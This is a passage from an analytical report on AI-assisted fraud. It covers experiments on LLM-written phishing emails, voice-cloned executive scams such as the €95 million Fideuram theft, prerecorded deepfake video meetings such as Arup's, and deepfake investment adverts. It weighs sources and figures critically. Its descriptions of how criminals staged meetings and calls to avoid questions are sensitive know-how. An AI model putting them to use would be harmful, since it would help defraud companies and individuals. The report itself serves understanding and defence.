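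Heiding and colleagues see their result as evidence of rapid progress since an earlier test with 112 people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports click rates in that test of up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails designed by people. Between the two tests, the AI rate rose by about 10 points and the human rate fell by about 25, so the two are now level mainly because the human emails did worse. The researchers' own ratings are better evidence of progress. They would have left 71% of the newer AI emails unchanged, compared with 25% a year earlier.

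### The assumptions behind 50 times more profit

Heiding and colleagues also claim that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model can be written as

profit per email = (p × q × m) − (w × t + C)

where p is the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to money, m the amount taken, w the hourly wage the criminal gives up, t the hours spent on each email and C any other cost per email. Only p comes from the experiment. For m they use an industry average of $136. Having found no credible figure for q, they borrow the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, from 0.6% to 7.9%. The wage is either the American average of $34.55 or a global average of $2.25. An expert email takes 30 minutes and an automated one takes one minute.

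With the highest q and the lower wage, the criminal earns about $342 an hour with automation and $9.40 without it, a ratio of 36. Nearly all of this advantage comes from sending 60 emails an hour instead of two, since the profit per email is about $5.70 with automation and $4.70 without. With the middle value of q, the ratio is about 80, but only because the hourly profit without automation is close to zero.

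In the model, the expert spends half an hour on each recipient, yet the expert email with the 54% click rate was a single text sent to 24 people. If half an hour had covered all 24, the expert would have earned about $277 an hour and the advantage would almost have disappeared. Heiding and colleagues reasonably reply that one email would not suit a more varied group, but the expert's click rate would then also need to be measured again.

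The model also leaves out the time it takes to get money from someone who has clicked, as its authors acknowledge. If each successful theft needs two more hours of work, the ratio of 36 falls to about 7, because the automated operation then spends most of its time dealing with victims.

Building the program also costs an estimated $16,120. At the lower wage, automation saves about a dollar per email compared with an expert, so a criminal would have to send roughly 16,000 emails to recover that cost, not the 5,000 or so that Heiding and colleagues mention. Automation probably makes personalised phishing cheaper, but the figure of 50 comes mostly from the assumed working times.

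### From a click to a payment

In both experiments a click opened a harmless page, and nothing after the click was measured. A criminal who wanted a payment would usually still need the victim to type in a password, and would have to get past any second login step, find a suitable invoice in the mailbox and persuade someone with authority to pay it. The bank might also stop the transfer. Many BEC emails contain no link, only new bank details.

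Clicks on different emails may not be equally useful to an attacker. Someone who follows a link to reset a password expects to type one in, whereas someone who follows a link to a conference programme may become suspicious when the page asks for a login. An email that gets 1.8 times as many clicks could therefore yield either fewer or more stolen passwords. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which similarly concluded that organisations should measure how many people give away their passwords and how many report the email, not just how many click.

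### Detection and defences

The university let the emails bypass its spam filter for the experiment, so the click rates cover only people who received them. The filter would have made little difference, since the university's commercial security software flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested it. The fictitious senders' names recurred across many messages, which could have exposed the campaign, but only after someone noticed the pattern.

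Language models may be better filters. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, while GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the volunteers. Eighteen emails are far too few to estimate how often such a filter would block real invoices.

Czybik and colleagues mainly recommend limiting the damage after a click, by requiring a second login step and giving each account access only to what it needs. They also recommend covering personalised emails in training and publishing fewer unnecessary personal details. Someone about whom a search finds nothing is hard to target this way, but an organisation that only trims its staff pages may gain little, because people with short profiles clicked twice as often in the experiment as those with long ones.

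## The cloned voice in the €95 million Fideuram fraud

The phishing experiments stopped at a click, so they can't show how criminals get from a believable message to a payment. In February 2026, a group of criminals took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, by deceiving its chairman, Paolo Molesini. They reportedly cloned the voice of a lawyer he knew. Besides the clone, which made the headlines, they used written messages, forged documents and the chairman's authority over his staff.

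### From the first message to the last transfer

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed chronology, relaying a seizure decree from a Milan court. The article reads like a machine translation from Italian, so its details need some caution, although its main sums are close to those in the Italian press.

On 23 February Molesini received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It came from a number he didn't know, but the familiar tone and the references in it persuaded him. The impostor wrote that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and that the money had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) gives another reason for using Fideuram, technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, and adds that nearly €100 million is a normal sum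 for such a deal.

Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman. The caller said he was the intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice, but the real Nastasi knew nothing about the call. The impostor asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement. He also sent a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper.

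Molesini still needed his finance department to make the transfers. According to Williams, the head of finance and treasury had received a WhatsApp message of his own from someone posing as the company's chief executive, saying that Molesini would contact him about urgent and confidential payments. When Molesini asked for the transfers, the finance head had already been told to expect the request.

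The first transfer, €4.98 million to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI, left the same day. Six more transfers went to other Portuguese companies on 24 February. On 25 February, Fideuram sent four payments totalling €42.565 million to a company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that all the money left within a few hours, which does not fit these dates.

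Accounts also differ on who noticed the fraud. According to Williams, Banco BPI warned Fideuram on 25 February that the payments looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) credits the bank's internal controls and doesn't mention a warning from Portugal. Both could be true if those controls flagged the payments after Banco BPI's warning. Fideuram then contacted the receiving banks, one of which blocked and returned more than €40 million. Prosecutors in Milan worked with magistrates in Lisbon to freeze another €13 million.

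### How much rests on anonymous sources

The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September 2026, seven months after the fraud. Il Post, il Giornale, Forbes Italia and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) retell Corriere's article, so they do little to corroborate it. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter for its account of the cloned voice, the chairman's instruction to his finance department, and the amounts stolen and recovered. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

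The use of a cloned voice is one of the less certain parts of the story. None of these outlets describes a recording of the call or a forensic analysis of one. In Williams's reconstruction, an impostor contacts Molesini using Nastasi's name, but Williams doesn't mention an artificial voice. A good mimic might have been just as convincing, particularly to a listener who was expecting a lawyer.

Cloning is more plausible because prosecutors in Milan are investigating two other bank frauds in which criminals used cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a bank manager authorised payments of about €24 million in May 2026. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Investigators have not connected the three cases.

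TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* claims that no humans were behind the call. Reuters, its source, reported only that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. A person could have spoken through voice conversion software or typed the lines for a clone to read out. The case is therefore evidence about voice cloning, but it is not evidence that an automated caller can deceive a bank chairman.

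### Where the money went and how much is missing

The published sums don't agree. Reuters reported about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained.

| Account | Returned or frozen | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | About €53 million | €36 million | €89 million |
| TechSpot | €53 million | "The rest", so €42 million | €95 million |
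| il Giornale, 26 September | €59 million | €36 million | €95 million |
| Williams, relaying the decree | €55.7 million | About €39.5 million | €95.2 million |

The €42 million figure is €95 million minus Reuters' €53 million, which looks like a rounded sum of the "more than 40" million returned from Hong Kong and the 13 million frozen in Portugal. The exact amounts in the decree add up to €55.7 million. If another €3.5 million was recovered between the seizure in May and the news reports in September, the missing amount would fall from €39.5 million to €36 million and the recovered amount would rise to il Giornale's €59 million. That would reconcile most of the figures, but none of these outlets reports such a recovery.

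By Williams's account, the decree's figures show that €52.6 million, or 55%, went first to Portugal and €42.6 million went to Hong Kong, although the money is commonly said to have gone mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram recovered everything it had sent to Hong Kong on the day of the alarm, but about three-quarters of what it had sent to Portugal on the two days before was gone, much of it apparently converted into cryptocurrency. A single day seems to have made a great difference, although the banks may also have reacted differently.

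### What the clone added

The WhatsApp message supplied the request, the authority of the group's chief executive and the reason for secrecy. Writing it required knowing the people involved and how they wrote to each other, but not imitating a voice. The forged papers supplied the account details and made the deal look like ordinary legal work. An image generator could have helped make them, but Evaldas Rimasauskas had forged contracts and signatures a decade earlier without one.

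The clone made an unknown caller sound like Nastasi, whom Molesini trusted. Any fluent speaker could have claimed to represent A&O Shearman, but few could have passed for Nastasi with someone who knew him. Il Post notes that recordings of such a prominent person are easy to find in interviews, conference talks and company videos. The criminals apparently didn't attempt a call as Messina, perhaps because Molesini knew his own chief executive's way of talking too well, or because a question about the group's business would have exposed them. The call also seemed to provide confirmation from a second person, a lawyer at another firm.

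After that, the criminals no longer needed the cloned voice. The finance head received his instruction from the real chairman, so even a perfect test for artificial voices on his telephone would have found nothing wrong. The criminals had prepared him with a text message. They had to deceive only the chairman thoroughly, because his position in the bank then did much to persuade the finance head.

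The clone's effect depends on whether Molesini still had doubts before the call. If the unfamiliar number still bothered him, a voice he recognised may have convinced him. If the message had already done so, as Williams's account suggests, the call may have added little. An older fraud that relied on human impersonators comes close to showing what would have happened without the clone. il Giornale lists the engineering group Maire Tecnimont among earlier Italian victims. India's Economic Times reported in January 2019 that criminals wrote to the head of the group's Indian subsidiary from an address resembling the group chief executive's. They then held conference calls about a secret acquisition in China, in which several people played the chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other managers. The subsidiary sent about $18.6 million to Hong Kong.

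The plot was nearly the same, down to the lawyer, and the report mentions no cloned voices, so this type of fraud did not require a clone, even if deceiving Molesini did. Even so, il Giornale calls the use of a clone at Fideuram a leap in quality. It probably improves one part of the plot, because the criminals no longer need a target who doesn't know the voices well, or an actor who can copy them.

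### A confirmation from the same people

il Giornale describes the fraud as a performance over three channels: WhatsApp, telephone and email. To Molesini they would have looked like separate pieces of evidence. A chief executive had asked for something, a lawyer from another firm knew about it, and the firm's paperwork matched what both had told him. But if one group controls all three channels, the agreement between them shows only that the group kept its story straight.

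The call was the most persuasive of the three because people treat a conversation as a check on a written message. But the criminals had placed it themselves, so it could not verify the message as a callback would. They also gave the finance head a false confirmation before Molesini contacted him. When Molesini did, two senior people seemed to know about the deal, an impostor and Molesini, whom the criminals had already deceived.

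This also explains why requiring two people to approve a payment did not help much here. The rule protects the bank if the second person checks the request independently, but the finance head seems to have had only the chairman's word and the criminals' message to go on.

### The energy firm in 2019 and Massimo Moratti in 2025

The best-known early case of voice cloning being used against an executive dates from March 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported it that August in *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case*, relying on the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the company. The head of a British energy firm took a call he believed was from the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the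 voice, and paid.

The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the British executive had noticed that the reimbursement had not arrived and that the third call came from an Austrian number, so he refused, although the voice was presumably as good as it had been the first time. The money had already moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places. As at Fideuram, the public evidence that the voice was cloned is second-hand, in this case the judgement of the insurer's fraud expert.

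In early 2025 criminals imitated Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, in calls to some of the country's richest people. L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* describes how they asked for money to free journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. No such hostages existed. Massimo Moratti, a businessman and former president of Inter Milan football club, sent nearly €1 million. According to nss magazine, the criminals promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the victims. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reported that investigators found Moratti's money in Dutch accounts and that the criminals had asked him for another million. Prosecutors later returned almost all of the money he had sent.

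| | Energy firm, 2019 | Moratti, 2025 | Fideuram, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice imitated | The parent company's chief executive | A government minister | A lawyer |
| What the voice was for | Making the request | Making the request | Confirming a request already made in writing |
| Reason given | Urgent payment to a supplier | Ransom for hostages | Secret purchase of a bank |
| Money sent | €220,000 | Nearly €1 million | About €95 million |
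| Outcome | Moved to several countries; the insurer covered the loss | Almost all returned | €36 million to €42 million missing |

The amounts rose more than 400-fold between the first case and the last, but this doesn't show how much more effective voice cloning became. The head of a subsidiary, a wealthy private individual and the chairman of a bank can send very different sums, and three cases chosen by journalists can't establish a trend. Rimasauskas had already obtained more than €95 million from Facebook and Google with emails and invoices.

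The voice's role changed between the two cases. In 2019 the executive could have stopped the fraud by doubting one caller, while Molesini would have had to doubt a message, a call and a set of legal papers that all supported each other. The criminals' basic method stayed the same. They imitated someone the victim would not want to disappoint, demanded speed, usually asked for secrecy and placed the call themselves. The only suspect prosecutors have named in the Fideuram case may connect it to older frauds of this kind. Williams found the same name in the US Department of Justice's online archives. There it belongs to a man sentenced in 2018 to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and invented secret takeovers. Sky TG24 warns that the name in the Milan file could be a false identity, so the match proves little about who committed the fraud.

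### What listening tests show about a live call

Two studies from 2025 tested how well people can tell cloned voices from real ones. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, describes the experiment that Sun and colleagues cite in their survey. The 80% figure comes from a task in which listeners heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker and decided whether the two voices belonged to the same person. The 60% figure comes from judging voices one at a time, where guessing would have given 50%.

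*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, compared real voices with clones made from a few minutes of recordings. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. For artificial voices that did not copy a particular person, the figure was 41%.

Because the numbers are so close, the fact that a voice sounds human is almost no evidence that it is real. If half the voices are real and half are clones, a voice that a listener judges to be human has a 52% chance of being real. Judging a voice to be fake is no more reliable. The same listeners took 38% of the real voices for artificial ones, so an employee who hung up on everyone who sounded fake would cut off many genuine callers.

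The 80% figure is more relevant to the Fideuram call, because Molesini recognised a particular person. Suppose, for illustration, that after a WhatsApp message someone thinks the request is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent, and that a call follows either way. Suppose also that the real lawyer always sounds like himself and that an unaided mimic passes for him one time in ten. Recognising the voice then raises the chance that the request is genuine from 50% to 91%. If the criminals use a clone that passes eight times in ten, the chance rises only to 56%. Someone who still trusts a familiar voice as much as before will be far too confident that the request is genuine.

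A live call differs from these tests in several ways, not all of which favour the criminal. The test listeners had been forewarned and only had to judge the voices, while Molesini was arranging an urgent deal with a caller whose role fitted the message he had just received. An ordinary telephone line also removes some of the detail that might give a clone away. And accusing a senior lawyer of being a machine is embarrassing if he turns out to be real, a risk that listeners in an experiment don't face.

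On the other hand, the listeners were judging strangers. Someone who has known the speaker for years may notice a wrong turn of phrase or a joke he would never make. In a conversation the criminal also has to answer questions without long pauses, while a recording in an experiment only has to sound right for a few seconds. Neither study measured the net effect of these advantages and disadvantages, so 80% is not an estimate of how often a cloned call to an executive succeeds.

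We can't get that estimate from reported cases either, because nobody knows how many calls fail. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) describes one failed attempt, in which a caller imitated Ferrari's chief executive and asked one of the company's executives to prepare a large sum for a deal in China. The executive became suspicious and Ferrari lost nothing. In many similar attempts, the target probably hung up and never reported the call.

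## Synthetic video in the Arup meeting and in investment advertisements

In January 2024, two years before the Fideuram fraud, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup sent criminals HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video meeting with what appeared to be his chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later concluded that everyone else in the meeting was fake and that he had been watching a recording. Criminals also use synthetic video in advertisements, where a politician or celebrity seems to recommend an investment.

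### From a suspicious email to 15 transfers

The employee worked in Arup's finance department. In *‘Everyone looked real’*, Kong reports that the employee received a message in mid-January about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. He had doubts but joined the video meeting anyway. According to China Daily (2024), his suspicions faded once he saw what appeared to be the chief financial officer and colleagues on the screen.

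The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes an encrypted meeting with four to six members of staff. The deepfaked chief financial officer spent most of it giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging about HK$13 million each. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) recounts that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. The police received a report on 29 January. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It added that they had not compromised its internal systems.

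Accounts differ on how the employee received the payment orders. In Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, the fake officer asked for all 15 transfers during the meeting. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police version, in which the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. If the police are right, the video only had to convince the employee that the deal was real. The criminals could send account numbers and amounts later, and change them if a bank blocked a payment.

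The employee's early doubts make this a better case than Fideuram for judging what AI added. Fideuram's chairman may already have believed the first message before he heard a familiar voice, whereas the Arup employee distrusted his message and paid only after the meeting. He probably would not have paid without the synthetic video. Other contact may also have helped persuade him, since the criminals reached Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call, according to The Standard. They also told other Arup employees to attend the group meeting. This kind of fraud can succeed without synthetic video, as it did at Maire Tecnimont's Indian subsidiary, where the impersonators were human.

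### Why a recording was enough

Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who presented the case, told reporters that the criminals had impersonated everyone in the meeting except the victim. He also said that the videos were recordings and involved no dialogue with the victim, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The government repeated in June that there had been no interaction. The criminals made the videos from public video and audio of the people they imitated, including clips on YouTube.

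The exact technique is less clear. China Daily (2024) described the criminals as putting real people's faces onto other footage, which is face swapping, and also as matching existing footage to recorded voices, which is closer to dubbing. The criminals could have done either before the meeting began.

Faking a video call is much easier when the video is made in advance. The criminals can write a script, generate each speaker separately and arrange the clips to look like the windows of a video call. If a sentence sounds wrong or a face flickers when it turns, they can make that clip again. It doesn't matter if the software takes an hour to produce a minute of video, because the victim sees only the finished recording.

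Mistakes in a live imitation can't be re-recorded. The software must replace an actor's face many times a second while converting the actor's voice and keeping the lips and sound in sync. The actor must also know enough about the company to answer a question about last month's accounts. A meeting with five live impostors would require five such actors, or an automated system that could hold a conversation as several people. A meeting prepared in advance needs only synthetic video and cloned voices, and the software doesn't have to understand what the victim says.

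A recording cannot answer questions, so criminals have to stage the meeting so that nobody asks any, as they did at Arup. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. The supposed boss claims to be very busy and leaves immediately after giving instructions.

### Later meetings in Hong Kong and Singapore

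The method worked again in Hong Kong on 20 May 2024, three days after *Fortune* published Arup's confirmation. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message in the name of the chief financial officer at its British head office, then spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with someone who appeared to be him. The impostor ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe that the criminals altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The recording went unchallenged for nearly half an hour, which suggests that employees will listen to a senior manager for longer than one might expect.

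The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how criminals used a deepfake video meeting to deceive the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore. On 24 March 2025, the director received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who announced a meeting about restructuring the regional business. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting in which the criminals used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and others. On 26 March he transferred over US$499,000 to a Singapore company's account.

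The criminals moved most of the money to Hong Kong and asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March. That request made the director suspicious, and he alerted his bank, which alerted the police. By the following day, officers in Hong Kong and Singapore had secured the whole sum. The police account does not specify whether the deepfakes were live or prepared in advance.

In a May 2026 case, criminals made a recording seem responsive. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), they seemed to be choosing business professionals who had dealt with government officials before. Posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, they asked the victim in a WhatsApp message and an email for urgent funds related to the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. They used a forged letter, with what looked like the prime minister's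 signature, to promise that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom meeting that appeared to include Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam and foreign officials.

The Singapore Police Force analysed footage of the meeting in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through one account instead of the participants' own accounts. The background was distorted and partly hid the Zoom logo. The police inferred from these signs that the criminals had laid false speech over recorded videos. Since only some portions were deepfaked, parts of the meeting may have been ordinary footage with a new soundtrack, which is even easier to make.

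Yet the fake prime minister's closing remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance. The criminals knew whom they had invited, so they could record that line beforehand. It would have given the victim strong evidence that the prime minister could see him. He also had a reason to stay quiet, because someone attending a briefing by heads of government expects mainly to listen.

Afterwards someone posing as a lawyer contacted him, and he transferred at least S$4.9 million in several payments. On 14 May he felt something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

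| Case | People imitated in the meeting | Live or prepared | Money sent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Prepared | About HK$200 million | None reported by June 2024 |
| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | Chief financial officer | Prepared | Nearly HK$4 million | None reported by June 2024 |
| Multinational, Singapore, March 2025 | Chief executive and others | Not stated | Over US$499,000 | All of it |
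| Private individual, Singapore, May 2026 | Prime minister, president and other officials | Prepared | At least S$4.9 million | None reported within two days of discovery |

In both Singapore cases, the criminals left the conversation to a supposed lawyer on the phone or WhatsApp. The same division of labour appears in the largest prosecution so far, in which the US Department of Justice charged three men over the theft of about $129 million from companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. The department adopted the phrase after an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026).

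Prosecutors allege that the men emailed employees in a chief executive's name, then used AI on a phone or video call to copy the executive's voice and sometimes his image. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. One of the defendants usually played the lawyer, reading from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). If the allegation is true, the gang had access to voice cloning and synthetic video but still relied on a person for the longest and least predictable conversation.

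The men allegedly imitated executives' faces only some of the time, so not all of the $129 million can be attributed to synthetic video. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal* (Greig, 2026) lists losses for six of the victims, including hospitals in Missouri and California and a bank in Rhode Island. Those losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the total. The charges have not reached trial, and the men were awaiting extradition from Spain and Britain in November 2026.

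A larger loss than Arup's came to light in October 2026. Criminals posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (2026). Singapore police seized millions of dollars of the money. The criminals used a WhatsApp call, but they could have used synthetic video, a cloned voice or a good mimic, so it is too early to count this as a deepfake fraud.

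### How rare these cases are

Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases. Two were the Arup case and the trading company case. In the third, a gang used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans totalling HK$200,000 in other people's names.

The legislator whose question prompted these figures had cited a study that reportedly found a ten-fold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024, but the police received one case in that quarter. The study probably counted other things as deepfake scams, such as attempts to pass online identity checks.

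The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* again gives three cases for the whole period from January to November 2024. The third this time was a romance and cryptocurrency syndicate that police broke up in October. Deception as a whole is far more common. The Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025 cites 20,760 cases in the first half of 2025, 4.3% more than a year before, which implies about 19,900 in the first half of 2024. Two of the 2024 cases, or about one in 10,000, involved deepfakes.

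The true share must be somewhat higher, because companies have good reasons to keep such losses quiet. Arup was not publicly named until months after it reported the fraud to the police. It is also not entirely clear which cases the police count. Chan described earlier cases in which criminals deceived victims in one-on-one video calls, but the Hong Kong figures include none before January 2024, so he may have meant cases elsewhere. Even if the police missed nine out of ten deepfake cases, deepfakes would have featured in only about one deception in a thousand.

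Failed attempts are even harder to count. Dezeen mentions one against the advertising group WPP. The American indictment refers to thousands of target companies, which suggests that most approaches failed, although many may have ended with an ignored email before any video call.

### From an advertisement to a deposit

The main weakness of the Arup recording was that it couldn't answer questions, but viewers don't expect an investment advertisement on Facebook to do that. The South China Morning Post reported that one fake video showed Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, urging residents to join "an investment plan with high returns". Earlier the same month, another had shown the financial secretary, Paul Chan, promoting a supposed government investment.

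The video usually directs viewers to a form or a chat, and a scammer then asks them for money. Fuller (2026) describes a typical case in *Hong Kong physiotherapist loses HK$5m in scam involving ‘beautiful assistant’*. A Facebook advertisement sent the victim to a WhatsApp chat, where the scammer recommended a fake investment app called SecuG Pro and asked for transfers. These later steps can be the same whether the advertisement uses a deepfake, a photograph or only text.

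In March 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the Swedish broadcaster SVT and their partners published *Scam Empire*, an investigation based on 1.9 terabytes of leaked files and recorded calls from two groups of fraudulent call centres. Outside marketers ran the advertisements, some of them deepfakes of people such as the British financial journalist Martin Lewis, and sold the call centres the contact details of people who responded. A seller at the call centre then phoned each person and asked for a small first deposit. Once the victim had paid, the sellers showed them invented profits and pressed for larger sums, often for months. At least 32,000 people paid in about $275 million, or roughly $8,600 each.

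Neither that total nor the FBI's $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses for 2025 measures how much the synthetic videos contributed. Fraudsters were using celebrities' photographs long before they could make deepfakes. Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over fraudulent advertisements that used his name and photograph. The marginal contribution of a deepfake is therefore only the losses it causes beyond those a photograph would have caused.

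The value of a better advertisement can be written as

extra profit = (extra responses × share who pay × average payment) − cost of handling the extra responses

A synthetic video can attract 50% more people than a photograph without raising profits by 50%. Suppose an advertisement with a photograph brings in 1,000 telephone numbers and 5% of those people eventually pay the average of $8,600. The call centre takes $430,000. If a synthetic video brings in 1,500 numbers and the additional people are just as easy to persuade, the call centre takes another $215,000, minus the wages of the sellers who call them. But if the sellers already have more numbers than they can call, the additional 500 are worth very little. People drawn in by a celebrity may also be more or less willing to pay than people who responded to a photograph.

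Some advertisements work without sellers. In a typical cryptocurrency "giveaway", a celebrity on a livestream promises to send back more than viewers pay in. Capstone Technologies Group's *Coinbase Blocks $4.7 Million in Transfers to Elon Musk Deepfake Scam* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, blocked $4.7 million in transfers to a giveaway that used a deepfake of Elon Musk on YouTube. Capstone sells security services and is reporting the figure second-hand, but the case suggests that a video can lead directly to a payment when the sum is modest and the viewer only has to press a button.

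### One rich target or many small ones

Arup lost about as much as 3,000 average victims paid to the call centres in *Scam Empire*. To steal that much, the criminals had to find someone who could order very large transfers, learn whom he would obey and imitate people he knew. They could reuse little of that work, since a video of Arup's chief financial officer is useless against any other company. If the employee had been suspicious enough to call head office before sending the money, the effort would have been wasted and the rest of the firm would have been on its guard.

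An investment advertisement with a fake video of a politician can make money even if a million people scroll past it and only a few dozen leave their numbers. The video can therefore be fairly crude, because people who notice the bad lip movements don't respond and cost the call centre nothing. Each victim takes weeks of calls, so most of the cost is human labour. The video only has to start conversations that salespeople will finish, whereas the one in the Arup fraud had to overcome one person's doubts.

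Because the advertisements are public, the person imitated can see the fake and complain, and the company selling the advertising space can take it down. But only the victim sees a private Zoom meeting, usually after signing a promise not to discuss it.

### Removing the advertisements

Hong Kong's police ask platforms to remove fake videos that officers find or that people report. Between November 2023 and the end of May 2024, the police recorded 21 fake clips of officials or celebrities, 19 of them reported by members of the public. The platforms removed all 21, and the police had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result.

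The figures can't establish that this was a success. A victim who reports a fraud months later is likely to describe the adviser and the app rather than the clip, and "direct result" leaves out losses that came through a long conversation. The number of clips was also still 21 at the end of November 2024, so the police had recorded no new ones in eight months. It is more likely that people had stopped reporting clips than that criminals had stopped making them. Hong Kong had no law at that time restricting the use of AI in social media content, and the government relied on existing law and on platforms' own rules.

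The platforms also earn money from the advertisements. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In them, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its systems banned an advertiser only when they estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. Meta called the 10% figure a rough estimate that included many legitimate advertisements. The figure also covers far more than deepfakes and investment fraud, so it doesn't measure the revenue from either. But that much revenue gives a company a reason to set a high threshold for bans, whatever technology the advertiser uses.

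Meta also told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, one of the few measured results that any platform has offered. But reports can fall because there are fewer scam advertisements, because the remaining ones are more convincing, or because users have given up reporting them. Money lost per million users, measured before and after a rule change, would be much more informative.

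In September 2025 Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonate government office-holders, including by using more facial recognition, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Facial recognition suits this problem because the scams depend on a well-known face, which software can compare with pictures of the real person. A year later, the police were warning of a surge in a different kind of Facebook advertisement. It used AI-generated images of police officers to sell fake services for recovering money lost to scams, according to AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026). If those officers do not exist, the software has no real person's face to compare with the images.

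## Cloned relatives and automated callers in telephone scams

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard sobbing that she took to be her daughter's. According to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), the caller said that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving and that the police had taken her phone. A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She put the money in a box, and a driver collected it from her house.

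In a second call, the criminals told Brightwell that the unborn child had died and that the family would not sue if she paid another $30,000. Before she paid again, a family friend phoned her with her real daughter, who was still at work, on the line.

### Why the cloning remains an inference

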